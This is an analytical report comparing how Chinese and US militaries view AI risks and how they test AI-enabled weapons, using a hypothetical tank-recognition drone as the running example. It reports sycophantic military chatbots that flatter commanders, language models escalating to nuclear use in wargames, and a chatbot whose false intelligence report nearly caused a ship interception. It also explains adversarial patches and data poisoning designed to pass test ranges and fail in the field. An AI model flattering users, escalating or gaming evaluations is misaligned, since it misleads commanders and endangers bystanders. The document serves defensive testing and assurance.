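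Bresnick doesn't count how many articles mention each harm, so his study can't show which one worried the authors most. At least one author urged caution in applying military AI, but the authors as a group still favored developing it because they thought it gave the PLA its best chance of winning a future war. The US strategy of January 2026 rests on a similar judgment about the dangers of moving slowly.

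### What changed by 2025?

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. Most of the research was about making weapons and kill chains faster and better coordinated, but it also covered what might go wrong.

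Data was still a problem, especially underwater and in complex air combat, and so were the people using the systems. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that because a model can't take responsibility for what it does, its users must know its limits and units must settle in advance who is accountable. The PLA already complains of "five incapables", a list of things its officers struggle to do, including judging a situation independently and handling the unexpected. Officers with those weaknesses would find it hard to notice that an AI system's assessment of a battle was wrong.

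In the newer articles, experts worried a lot about what an enemy might do. They feared hidden backdoors in AI systems, attacks on the computing centers and power plants that the systems depend on, and fake signals, maps and videos made to fool the AI. Some warned that AI might only "change the nature of the fog of war" without clearing it.

Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, or AI systems acting outside human control. This looks like a sharp change from the articles Bresnick reviewed. Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested in these risks, may discuss them only in restricted journals, or may leave them to civilian experts.

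A simpler explanation is that the two studies covered different kinds of articles. Bresnick searched for articles on deterrence and nuclear weapons, while Wang and colleagues reviewed 16 mostly technical journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*. Several of the escalation articles that Bresnick cites appeared in international relations journals such as *Foreign Affairs Review*, which is not among the 16. American engineering papers on missile guidance don't often discuss nuclear crises either. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show that Chinese experts stopped worrying about accidental war.

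Wang and colleagues did find one related argument, from Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology, who warned that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. Chinese writers usually use this phrase to mean the United States. The danger in this account comes from the other side's AI working well, so better assurance would not reduce it.

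The review also found no articles on making military AI "politically reliable", although China's civilian regulators care a great deal about chatbot output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may assume that any AI it uses already meets political requirements.

### Invented facts and flattering answers

Bresnick's articles predate the spread of chatbots, and newer Chinese warnings address chatbots' errors. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", producing false statements as fluently as true ones. *PLA Daily* published a warning about this in March 2025, and Wang and colleagues found many PLA researchers who shared the concern. Some added that AI makes mistakes no human would make, which users may miss because they don't think to look for them. In August 2026, Chinese combat aircraft engineers warned about models that invent military data.

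Invented data can do damage well before a battle. If a model generates a false range for an enemy missile and an engineer uses it in a simulation, every result that depends on the simulation will be wrong, and the error may be hard to trace.

In June 2026, *PLA Daily* warned about sycophancy, the tendency of some models to tell users what they want to hear. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper called it a "severe threat" to operations. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to like being agreed with, so this training can reward agreement over accuracy. If a commander who already favored attacking from the north asked a sycophantic model to assess the plan, the model would find reasons to support it and play down a minefield there.

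The newspaper expected such errors to raise the risk of tactical and strategic miscalculations, and therefore of losses and collateral damage. At least one article for Chinese soldiers thus connects unreliable AI with harm to bystanders. It does not tell officers to give up a system that wins battles but endangers civilians, since a commander misled by flattery is also more likely to lose.

Sycophancy is an awkward problem for the PLA because it weakens the safeguard the PLA talks about most, which is that human commanders have the final say. Lim's counts, described earlier, show how regularly *PLA Daily* insists on this. A commander with a sycophantic assistant still makes the final decision, but the assistant repeats the commander's own view instead of offering an independent second opinion.

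Western researchers have similar worries. Jonathan Kwik's *Digital yes-men* (2025), published by the Dutch Asser Institute, examined sycophantic military AI assistants ten months before the *PLA Daily* article and recommended better design and better user training. Defense One describes two American studies from early 2026. Researchers at Wharton found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the model's judgment even when they know it is wrong. A Princeton paper found that flattering chatbots give people false confidence and reinforce what they already believe. As Defense One describes them, neither study was specifically about soldiers, who have stronger reasons to check but may have much less time.

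### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-known American case of misplaced trust in an automated weapon involved Patriot, an Army air defense system that did not use machine learning. Patriot detects objects with radar, classifies them by rules in its software, and can fire automatically unless its crew intervenes. On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. On April 2, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot that a radar had locked on to him, and he fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery.

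A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Like the looser setting of the tank recognizer, the programmed criteria were very broad. They covered many such missiles from around the world, although the known Iraqi threat would have justified tighter criteria. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed as well. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

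In January 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, reported on how Patriot had performed in the war. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, destroying eight and probably the ninth, so the system was very reliable by the measure that mattered most to its users. But it also killed three allied airmen in less than two weeks. The task force found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and recommended giving operators more control.

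Michael Vane, the general who then commanded the Army's air defense center, was troubled by what he saw as uncritical trust in automation and asked Army researchers to investigate. John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the work, found that crews had trained mainly on routine drills, which left them poorly prepared to notice when the software was wrong. At the Tornado shootdown, a human could have stopped the weapon but had little basis for deciding to do so.

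Patriot's rules were written down, so investigators could identify which criterion was too broad. If a trained model had made the same mistake, they might have found only that the Tornado resembled something in the model's training data.

### The ship that wasn't carrying nuclear parts

American researchers have also worried that AI could help start or widen a war. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* describes war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as strategic decision-makers. The fictional crises resembled Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a Chinese threat to Taiwan. Almost all the models tended to escalate, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. No military was proposing to let these models decide on a nuclear strike. They are now several generations old, so the experiment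 is better evidence of what worried researchers at the time than of how a current model would behave.

In the spring of 2026, a much less ambitious use of AI nearly caused a real confrontation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces prepared to intercept it.

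*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, gives more details from the same CNN investigation. It reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a report. Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer review uncovered the mistake. CNN's sources called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

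It is uncertain how close the two countries came to war. Boarding a ship can end in a protest and an apology, and the sources' phrase is a judgment about something that didn't happen. The review did work, but only after the operation was under way. More important for assurance, no weapon malfunctioned and the chatbot was doing office work, so Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapon systems, would not have required anyone to test it. Once the answer was in a properly formatted report, readers had little reason to suspect that its central claim came from a chatbot.

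Feng quotes two Chinese analysts, who both read the case as a warning about haste and poor checking. Shen Yi of Fudan University argued that AI's advantages become risks when speed comes before verification. He called for China and the United States to set up ways to keep technical failures from becoming security crises, and thought they could do this without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommended the old intelligence practice of checking information against several sources.

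Feng doesn't report either analyst complaining that the chatbot had made American forces less effective. But they were discussing a Chinese ship, and Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, had an incentive to present the episode as an American failure and China as reasonable. Neither man speaks for the PLA. Their remarks show that Chinese commentators can readily describe unreliable AI as a danger to peace, at least when the AI is American.

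The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that some American officials similarly warned that mishaps with AI could lead to "catastrophic miscalculations".

### When is AI to blame for civilian deaths?

Another case from the same war shows how hard it can be to connect civilian deaths to AI. In late February 2026, an American missile hit an elementary school in Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports more than 150 deaths, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* estimates that 120 children died. Critics quickly blamed AI because American forces were reportedly using it to select targets on a large scale for the first time.

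Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the central failures were that somebody missed an intelligence analyst's note and that systems that should have shared information were not connected.

If those accounts are right, testing a target-selection model on its own would not have prevented the strike. A model can process its data without error and still recommend striking a school if the data doesn't identify the building as one. The Decoder adds that AI is supposed to close such gaps in the targeting system. It may well help, since software could search for a missed note faster than a person could, but the military would then have to assure another system whose mistakes could kill children.

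### Are the two lists the same?

Every harm named by the Chinese experts Bresnick studied has an American counterpart. Directive 3000.09 treats attacks on civilians and friendly forces as unintended engagements. In its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, the Defense Department tried to overcome troops' reluctance to use systems they don't trust. Schneider and CNN's sources worried about accidental escalation. American researchers share *PLA Daily*'s worry about machines that weaken human judgment. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano 2026), written for the US National Defense University, discusses how growing autonomy changes people's part in decisions.

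Chinese and American experts differ more on less central concerns. Chinese authors write about the PLA's lack of combat experience, which is a smaller problem for the US military because it has fought several recent wars. Wang and colleagues found that the Chinese military publications they reviewed rarely discuss AI acting outside human control, a subject that comes up often in Western writing on AI. Chinese experts may be less concerned about it, but the technical journals in the review are weak evidence of that.

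Nobody has ranked these harms by counting how often each one appears in comparable Chinese and American texts. Comparing a Chinese engineer's article about jamming with Directive 3000.09 would make China seem to care about performance and the United States about civilians, but comparing a Chinese legal scholar's article on controlling autonomous weapons with the January 2026 strategy could give the opposite impression.

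*PLA Daily*'s article on sycophancy and *Defense One*'s report on chatbots describe almost the same danger. Specialists in both countries also worry about accidental war.

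## How does each military test an AI system before fielding it?

Experts in both countries expect unreliable AI to kill the wrong people, lose battles or start wars. Testing a system before it enters service is the best chance to find its faults before they do harm. The US rules are detailed and mostly public, so we can follow the tank-spotting drone through most of its tests. The PLA's stages of testing are public, but its detailed rules are not.

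American developmental testing is meant to find faults while engineers are still designing a system. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it is fit for combat. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, contains the main rules for operational testing of AI. For developmental testing, the department published two advisory guidebooks in 2025, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September.

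### Testing the drone in the United States

The CDAO has published frameworks that divide testing into four areas: the AI model, the system that contains it, the people who use it, and realistic operations. The February guidebook has a section on these frameworks.

Testers start with the recognizer on its own, running on a computer. The manual distinguishes four data sets. Developers use a training set to adjust the model's weights and a validation set to choose its settings. They share a third set with the government's testers so that both can check the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It shares no examples with the other three, must represent real operations, and includes conditions new to the model.

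Hiding the fourth set matters because the manual lets developers repeat the training until the model reaches its required scores. A team that can see the test photographs may, without meaning to cheat, keep adjusting the model until it does well on those particular photographs. Hidden photographs taken at dusk would show that a model works only at noon. But every time testers report a failing score, the developers learn a little about the hidden set, so testers have to keep adding to it.

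The test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of real tanks that the recognizer finds, which was 98% at the looser setting in the earlier example. Precision is the share of "tank" reports that are correct. It fell from about 90% at the strict setting to 66% at the looser one, so including precision in the test results would reveal the extra trucks misreported as tanks, which overall accuracy hides.

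Precision also depends on the mix of vehicles in the test. If testers used 100 tanks and 100 trucks, the looser setting would flag about one truck as a tank, and its precision would be 99%. In a region with 100 tanks and 50,000 trucks, the same model's precision would be about 16%. A commander who sees only the first figure could send the drone to a place where five out of six reported tanks are trucks.

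Engineers then install the recognizer on the drone. A model that ran on a large computer may have to be made smaller to fit the drone's processor, which can reduce its accuracy, so the manual tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting it. Testers must also evaluate the consequences of possible errors. A false report on an analyst's map is less dangerous than one that goes straight to a missile's guidance system.

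The third area is the combination of human and machine. Testers measure how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended and how much work it can handle. They also check whether users can predict what it will do, and whether they notice unexpected behavior in time to react, a measure on which the Patriot crews of 2003 would probably have done badly.

For the drone, testers could add known mistakes to the operators' screens and count how many the operators catch. Suppose they catch 80% of false reports. At the looser setting, 10 of the 50 flagged trucks would get past them, as many as at the strict setting with nobody checking. This result would hold only for the workload and time pressure in the test. Operators who have seen only correct reports for a month would probably catch fewer.

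Finally, troops use the drone in the field against people playing the enemy. The manual requires testers to collect evidence across the whole range of conditions in which units will use the system and to document unexpected outcomes. As part of this work, testers conduct live fire testing to examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. For AI, this must include attempts to deceive or corrupt the model. Testers can simulate conditions that are too rare or dangerous to stage, but they have to check that the simulation accurately represents the system and its surroundings.

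A test range usually has no civilian traffic. An exercise with tanks, decoys and jammers but no civilian trucks can't measure how often the drone would endanger truck drivers, however realistic the fighting is. The manual's requirement for representative data implies that the test should include civilian trucks, but it doesn't mention civilian vehicles.

### Which of these rules bind?

Every part of the department must follow the manual. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI-enabled systems in general, not just weapons. For example, it would cover an unarmed scout drone that could fall outside the directive.

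The manual is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the tank recognizer does. It excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until testing procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover an autopilot that learned to maneuver by trial and error, or the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in the spring of 2026. The department's general testing rules may still apply to such systems. But its most specific rules for testing AI omit generative models, even though its January 2026 strategy calls for putting new commercial models, most of them generative, into use within 30 days of release.

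Under the manual, tests of a model on its own "may include" checks on safety, bias and performance under attack, but tests of the model inside the full system "must include" an evaluation of how it interacts with the other components and with its users. The full system is a reasonable priority, since troops use all of it and another component may catch the model's errors. But an office could skip much of the testing of the model on its own and still comply.

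DOT&E can approve exceptions for systems on its oversight list. The department's new barrier-removal board may also be able to waive parts of the manual, but not the federal law that requires major weapon programs to complete operational testing before full production.

Program offices can ignore the guidebooks without breaking any rule. The September guidebook is, in its own words, "not a directive", and the February guidebook describes itself as the testing community's current consensus. The February guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, writing testable requirements, and using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a system can and cannot do. The September guidebook adds assurance cases, monitoring a system while it runs, and certifying it for one task at a time.

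### Where does safety come in?

The manual's stated purpose is to evaluate a system's "operational effectiveness, suitability, survivability, and lethality", with no separate criterion for safety. Effectiveness is whether troops can accomplish their mission with the system, and suitability is whether they can operate and maintain it in the field.

Safety does appear elsewhere in the manual, including in two requirements. Each program's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating system safety in the functions where AI is critical. Testers must also consider safety, along with the five ethical principles, when they judge effectiveness and suitability. The manual therefore requires a separate safety evaluation but no separate safety verdict, so a drone that finds enough tanks could still receive a good overall assessment despite a mediocre safety result.

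The manual describes system safety as, for example, minimizing accidents, mistakes or misuse that could cause unnecessary harm to "users, equipment, or other systems". That example leaves out bystanders such as truck drivers, but they have other protection. Test plans must satisfy Directive 3000.09 where it applies, and the directive treats attacks on people whom nobody meant to target as failures. This covers the drivers if the system is an armed drone. If it is an unarmed scout whose reports guide somebody else's missile, their protection rests mainly on the ethical principles. Neither those principles nor the manual sets an acceptable error rate.

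The September guidebook goes further, warning that when a machine takes physical actions without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. A soldier who is careless with a rifle can be blamed for an accident, but one who launches an autonomous drone according to its instructions has much less influence over what it does next. The February guidebook leaves a more detailed discussion of testers' role in safety engineering to a future edition.

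### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a requirement limits the recognizer to mistaking fewer than 1% of trucks for tanks, and testers want 95% confidence that it does. If its true error rate were exactly 1%, it would get each truck right with a probability of 0.99, and *n* trucks in a row with a probability of 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers need enough trucks to make such a lucky streak less than 5% likely. For any error rate *p*, this means:

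(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95% confidence that a recognizer's error rate is below 1%, testers need it to identify 299 trucks without a mistake. For an error rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995. Dividing three by the error rate gives about the right number. If the recognizer makes one mistake, testers need 473 trucks to support the 1% claim.

Good systems also often fail this test. A recognizer with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 trucks without an error. Its program office will be tempted to ask for another try, and repeated tries weaken the evidence. A recognizer exactly at the 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test by luck, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests. Anyone interpreting a pass therefore needs to know how many failed tests came before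 it.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use, and both conditions are hard to meet. A video of one truck may contain 299 frames, but they are close to a single trial, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause an error in the next.

An average error rate can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the drone has to work in four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and by day and night, which makes 24 combinations. If the recognizer were perfect in 23 of them but mistook one truck in five for a tank in the last, its average error rate would be about 0.8%, which meets the requirement. To rule this out, testers would need 299 error-free trials in each combination, or 7,176 in all.

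These numbers are much easier to reach when testing a model on a computer, which can classify 7,176 photographs in minutes. The hard part is finding photographs that represent the war zone. The numbers are harder to reach in live flights and tests with human operators, because each trial takes time, fuel and people. Testers can reduce the number of trials by drawing on earlier tests and simulations, and under the manual they should make the most of all relevant data.

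Engineers can also add a guard, such as a second sensor that checks each reported tank for heat from an engine of the right size. If the recognizer mistakes at most 1% of trucks for tanks, and the guard misses at most 10% of those errors, the combined system mistakes at most 0.1% of trucks for tanks. Showing that the guard misses fewer than 10% takes only 29 trials without a miss. But each trial needs a real error by the recognizer, and if it errs on one truck in a hundred, collecting 29 errors takes about 2,900 trucks, almost as many as testing without the guard. Engineers can save time by creating errors artificially, but the result then depends on whether those errors resemble real ones.

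Retraining undermines all of this evidence, because the 299 clean trials tested a particular set of weights. The new version may be better on average but worse at recognizing one kind of truck. According to the manual, even retraining on identical data can produce a different model, because training involves chance. Repeating the old test shows only how the new version performs under the old conditions. If engineers retrained the model because the enemy had changed its camouflage, the old test photographs don't show the new camouflage.

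The manual requires test plans to cover when and how often a model is retrained and what testing must follow. Program managers must also decide in advance what will trigger new tests once the system is in service. The manual doesn't specify how much testing is enough after a small change. An office that retrained its model every month and repeated the 299 trials each time would run 3,588 trials a year, so most offices will repeat only part of the test and rely on judgment for the rest.

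### The PLA's test stages

China's current regulations on testing military equipment took effect on February 10, 2022. CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022), which carries the official Xinhua notice, reports that they have 56 articles in 11 chapters and serve as the fundamental rule for this work. The full text does not appear to be public.

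The regulations divide testing into three stages: performance tests, combat tests and in-service assessment. After the performance tests, officials decide whether the design meets its specification, and after the combat tests, they decide whether the equipment should enter service. The first two stages roughly correspond to American developmental and operational testing.

The drone would first go to a test range, where engineers would measure, for example, how far away it can recognize a tank and how often it succeeds. A unit would then use it in conditions close to a real battle, probably with jamming and an opposing force. If the PLA accepted the drone, units would continue to record how well it worked in training and on operations. The public notices don't show how many trials each stage requires, what score counts as a pass, or whether testers count how often the drone mistakes a truck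 for a tank.

The purpose of China's weapons testing rules is clearer than their details. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defense publisher Janes, reports that the rules are meant to improve the capability of weapons developed in China. Press Trust of India's *Chinese president Xi Jinping orders combat testing of military equipment* reports an emphasis on efficient, combat-oriented tests. The EurAsian Times, citing Xinhua, reports that new weapons must be able to cope with computerized warfare driven by AI. That requirement concerns the kind of war a weapon will fight in and doesn't specify how to evaluate a neural network. No PLA regulation specifically on testing AI seems to be public.

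Two orders from 2025 affect the work around testing. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) describes 49 articles on quality control, costs, acceptance procedures, and "safety and confidentiality". The Chinese phrase is probably 安全保密, which usually refers to keeping secrets rather than preventing accidents. Xinhua's *Xi signs order on awarding military scientific research* (2025) describes the other order, which makes combat effectiveness "the sole benchmark" for military research prizes. Prize committees don't approve weapons, but the rule gives engineers little incentive to spend a year reducing false alarms unless they can show that the work helps the PLA fight.

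PLA officers have their own reasons to want strict tests. *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based*, by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, quotes a deputy brigade commander who warns against lowering standards so that equipment can pass. He argues that this wastes money and may "lead to combat defeat and endanger the lives of officers and soldiers". The think tank reads this as an acknowledgement that the PLA has probably fielded substandard equipment before. That may be right, though he might also have given the warning to prevent a problem. He wants to protect the PLA's own troops, so a drone that endangered them would fail by his standard even if it were deadly to the enemy.

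Simulation appeals to the PLA for the same reason it appeals to the Americans. *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare* (Zhong, Zhang and Wu, 2024), a paper from a PLA unit in Beijing, proposes splitting a combat test into subsystems and building digital models of each, along with the terrain and environment. Testers then compare the models with real trials and correct them. Zhong, Zhang and Wu applied the method to one piece of equipment and found it quicker and cheaper than live testing. It would make 2,995 trials affordable. But testers have to check the simulated battle against a real one, which is harder for an army with so little recent combat experience.

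### A Chinese standard for reliable AI

The most detailed public Chinese document on testing this kind of system is *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (T/CICC 35012-2025), which took effect on September 12, 2025. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, published it as a group standard (团体标准), a type that Chinese societies and industry associations issue for voluntary use. It is not part of the PLA's own series of national military standards, known as GJB.

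Both defense and civilian organizations helped draft the standard. Beihang University, which does a great deal of military research, is listed first. The other drafters include a software testing center of the ordnance industry, two institutes of the state shipbuilding company and an institute of the military electronics company CETC, but also an aircraft maintenance company, China Agricultural University and Britain's University of Warwick. The standard never mentions weapons, and one of its measures is the cost of downtime in yuan. It is good evidence of what engineers in the arms industry know about testing AI, but weak evidence of what the PLA requires from them.

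The standard defines the reliability of an intelligent system as its ability to keep its performance within an acceptable range when the data changes, somebody interferes with it or a component fails. It provides 36 numbered formulas, including those for accuracy, precision and recall. Like the American manual, it sets no pass marks, so each user decides what "acceptable" means.

Some of its methods address the problem of averages. It recommends reporting results for rare cases separately from overall results and setting separate thresholds for high-risk classes of event. This would expose a recognizer that fails only in one combination of terrain and weather. Another formula measures the share of examples that a model gets right under every kind of disturbance. If a model is 95% accurate in each of three conditions (fog, dust and jamming), its average is 95%, but it could get as few as 85%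 of the examples right in all three.

Adopters of the standard must cover extreme and boundary conditions in their test data. They must also keep at least one stable earlier version of a model to return to if a new one fails. The eighteen test methods, which range from doctoring images to deceiving sensors, are optional.

The standard shows signs of haste. Its printed formula for recall among a system's top-ranked results is the same as its formula for precision. It also measures the accuracy of data by variance, which is how widely the values are spread around their own average, so a rangefinder that always placed the same tank 50 meters too far away would get a perfect score. An experienced engineer would notice these mistakes, but a contractor who copied the formulas into a test plan could certify bad data.

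The standard covers safety only briefly. Users are to carry out an initial risk assessment covering 安全, 安全性, privacy and ethics. The first two terms presumably mean security and safety, but the standard defines neither. A later check on 安全性 covers data compliance, privacy protection and access control, which are mostly security matters. None of the 36 formulas measures harm to people, although precision would still reveal trucks that the drone mistook for tanks if the test included trucks.

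### What testers in each country complain about

The Chinese journal articles Bresnick studied were published between 2020 and 2022. Nearly all would have been written before the testing regulations could have had much effect, and all predate the CICC standard. The authors agreed that testing is essential if soldiers are to trust intelligent weapons, but they were unhappy with almost everything else about it.

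Their most basic complaint was that future wars are too complex and uncertain for anyone to test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario. They also found tests expensive, and some warned that tests could be dangerous. Testers lacked adequate standards, and the standardization of intelligent weapons in general was at an early stage. Some pointed out that nobody knew how to measure a system's intelligence. A missile's range can be measured in kilometers, but no comparable unit exists for how well a drone understands a battlefield. They expected people to distrust systems whose intelligence couldn't be verified.

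Bresnick found more recommendations than descriptions of existing problems, because these authors had only recently begun writing about testing AI. They asked for standard datasets for AI-enabled missiles, better simulation frameworks, and dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment. They also wanted manufacturers, network suppliers and users to test each component before it was connected to the others. A drone would have to pass tests by itself before joining a swarm, and the swarm would need testing as well.

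American testers make similar complaints in official guidance. In its February guidebook, the Department of Defense concedes that comprehensive testing in the traditional sense is no longer feasible for many AI components. Outputs are unpredictable, small changes in the input can have large effects, and systems change so quickly that testers struggle to generalize from any one test. In its September guidebook, the department says that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. It also says that its measures of how well humans and autonomous machines work together are not yet mature, which is close to the Chinese complaint about measuring intelligence. The National Academies committee that advised the Air Force in 2023 found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI.

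Chinese and American complaints overlap because much of the difficulty comes from the technology. The Chinese authors complain more about missing standards, while the Americans have plenty of documents but complain that the requirements in them are badly written.

### Independence, realism and publicity

| Document | Is it binding? | What counts as success | Where safety appears |
|---|---|---|---|
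| DoD Manual 5000.101, 2024 | Yes, throughout DoD | "operational effectiveness, suitability, survivability, and lethality" | A separate evaluation plan, but no separate verdict |
| US guidebook on AI-enabled systems, 2025 | No | A fielded system that "aligns with operational goals" | Mostly left for a later edition |
| US guidebook on autonomous systems, 2025 | No | "trusted mission capability across complex operational environments" | A section of its own; more responsibility for designers, developers and testers |
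| PLA test regulations, 2022 | Yes, throughout the PLA | Passing combat-oriented tests; detailed criteria not public | Not public |
| T/CICC 35012-2025 | No, voluntary | Performance that stays within an acceptable range | An initial risk assessment; no measure of harm to people |

In both countries, testing is supposed to be independent of the companies that make the weapons. Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, told the South China Morning Post that the main purpose of the 2022 regulations was to give the PLA the final decision, because it is the customer. This matters because state-owned corporations build nearly all of China's weapons. It is harder to tell whether testers are independent of the officials who want a weapon to succeed. The Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department manages weapons development and also contains a bureau for testing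 and appraisal.

The United States separates testing from development more clearly. Each service has operational testers outside its program offices, and DOT&E oversees them from outside the services, though the Department of Defense cut DOT&E's staff in 2025. The department's manual also requires testers to withhold their test sets from developers. The CICC standard forbids training on test data but doesn't specify who should hold the data, so a Chinese company could follow the standard and still evaluate its own system.

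American testers are less independent than they appear on the organization chart, because they depend on program managers for training data, technical specifications and computing power. If the contract doesn't give the government access to a supplier's model, testers may have to test it without examining its inner workings. The manual's instruction to work with program managers early on contract terms is sensible, but it doesn't help when the contract has already been signed.

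Both militaries want tests to resemble combat. DOT&E has described its job as telling troops and leaders "when and where to place" faith in their weapons, and the PLA's deputy brigade commander would probably agree. For both, the most natural way to make a test more realistic is to make the simulated enemy more capable. Adding farmers, ambulances and delivery trucks to the range would also make it more realistic but do little to show whether a weapon can beat that enemy.

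The two militaries differ most in how much they let outsiders see. DOT&E's website lists annual reports for every year from 2016 to 2024. The reports leave out classified results, but members of Congress and journalists can learn from them that a weapon has performed badly. The PLA publishes nothing comparable. Its testers may be equally critical in private, and the commander's remarks suggest that some are, but outsiders can't check whether the PLA has ever rejected an AI system for endangering bystanders.

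The voluntary Chinese standard is in some ways more specific than the binding American manual about systems that keep learning after they enter service. The manual requires testers to characterize new behavior as a system learns, and to support monitoring, alerts and a return to earlier versions if something goes wrong. The CICC standard includes these ideas and also proposes measuring how quickly the system adapts, how much its performance varies, how often engineers have to reverse a change, and how badly it performs at its worst while adapting. For the drone, the last measure would show how many trucks it might report as tanks while learning to see through a new kind of camouflage.

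## How do researchers protect military AI from deliberate deception?

In a war, the tank-spotting drone has to cope with people trying to fool it, as well as the distance, dust and bad light that it mostly faces on a test range. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's inputs, data or surroundings meant to make it err. Such attacks make error rates from testing less reliable, because an error that occurs with one truck in a thousand can become common if an enemy works out what was unusual about that truck and reproduces it.

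### How an attack works

An attacker who can access the data passing from the camera to the model can alter the image. A recognizer combines thousands of pixel values into a score. Many tiny changes that all push the score in the same direction can produce the wrong label, even if a person sees no difference in the image.

Other attackers change the physical scene instead of tampering with the electronics. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* quotes Matt Turek, a senior official at DARPA, on stickers that can make an algorithm overlook an object or mistake a tank for a school bus. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) point out in *APRICOT* that a printed pattern is usually more conspicuous than a digital change because it has to work from different angles and in different light. Their printed patches made detectors report objects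 that weren't there. An attack that hides a tank from a drone makes the unit lose a target, but if the attack makes the drone mistake a parked delivery truck for a tank, the driver may die.

An attacker who can add or change examples before training finishes can poison a model by teaching it something false. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals, gives the example of a poisoned model that does badly in one environment "while still performing well on test ranges". Testing the recognizer on 299 trucks without an error would normally support a claim about it, but would not expose this kind of poisoning. Each round of retraining gives the attacker another chance to poison the model.

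Attackers can also steal a model's weights, or learn about them by studying its answers. This makes the other attacks easier to design, though it does not mislead the model on its own.

### Training against the worst case

The best-known defense, adversarial training, shows the model attacks while it is still learning. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on attacks and defenses, credits Aleksander Madry and colleagues with writing it as a contest between an attacker and an engineer:

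min over *θ* of E [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*( *f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y* ) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside outwards.

- *x* is an image, such as a photograph of a truck, and *y* is its correct label.
- *δ* is the attacker's change to the image. ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, and *ε* is the largest size the attacker may use.
- *f* is the model and *θ* stands for its weights, so *f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*) is the model's answer to the altered image.
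- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets more wrong.
- "max" means that the attacker picks the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible.
- E is the average of these worst cases over all the images the model might meet. In practice, engineers use the average over their training images.
- "min" means that the engineer picks the weights that make this average as small as possible.

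A training program searches for a change to an image that fools the current model, adjusts the model's weights so that the change works less well, and moves on to the next image.

Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.1 on ordinary photographs and 2.0 on the worst altered versions, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training would lead to the first set because it minimizes loss on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training minimizes loss on the worst altered versions, so it would lead to the second set, even though that model does worse when nobody is attacking it.

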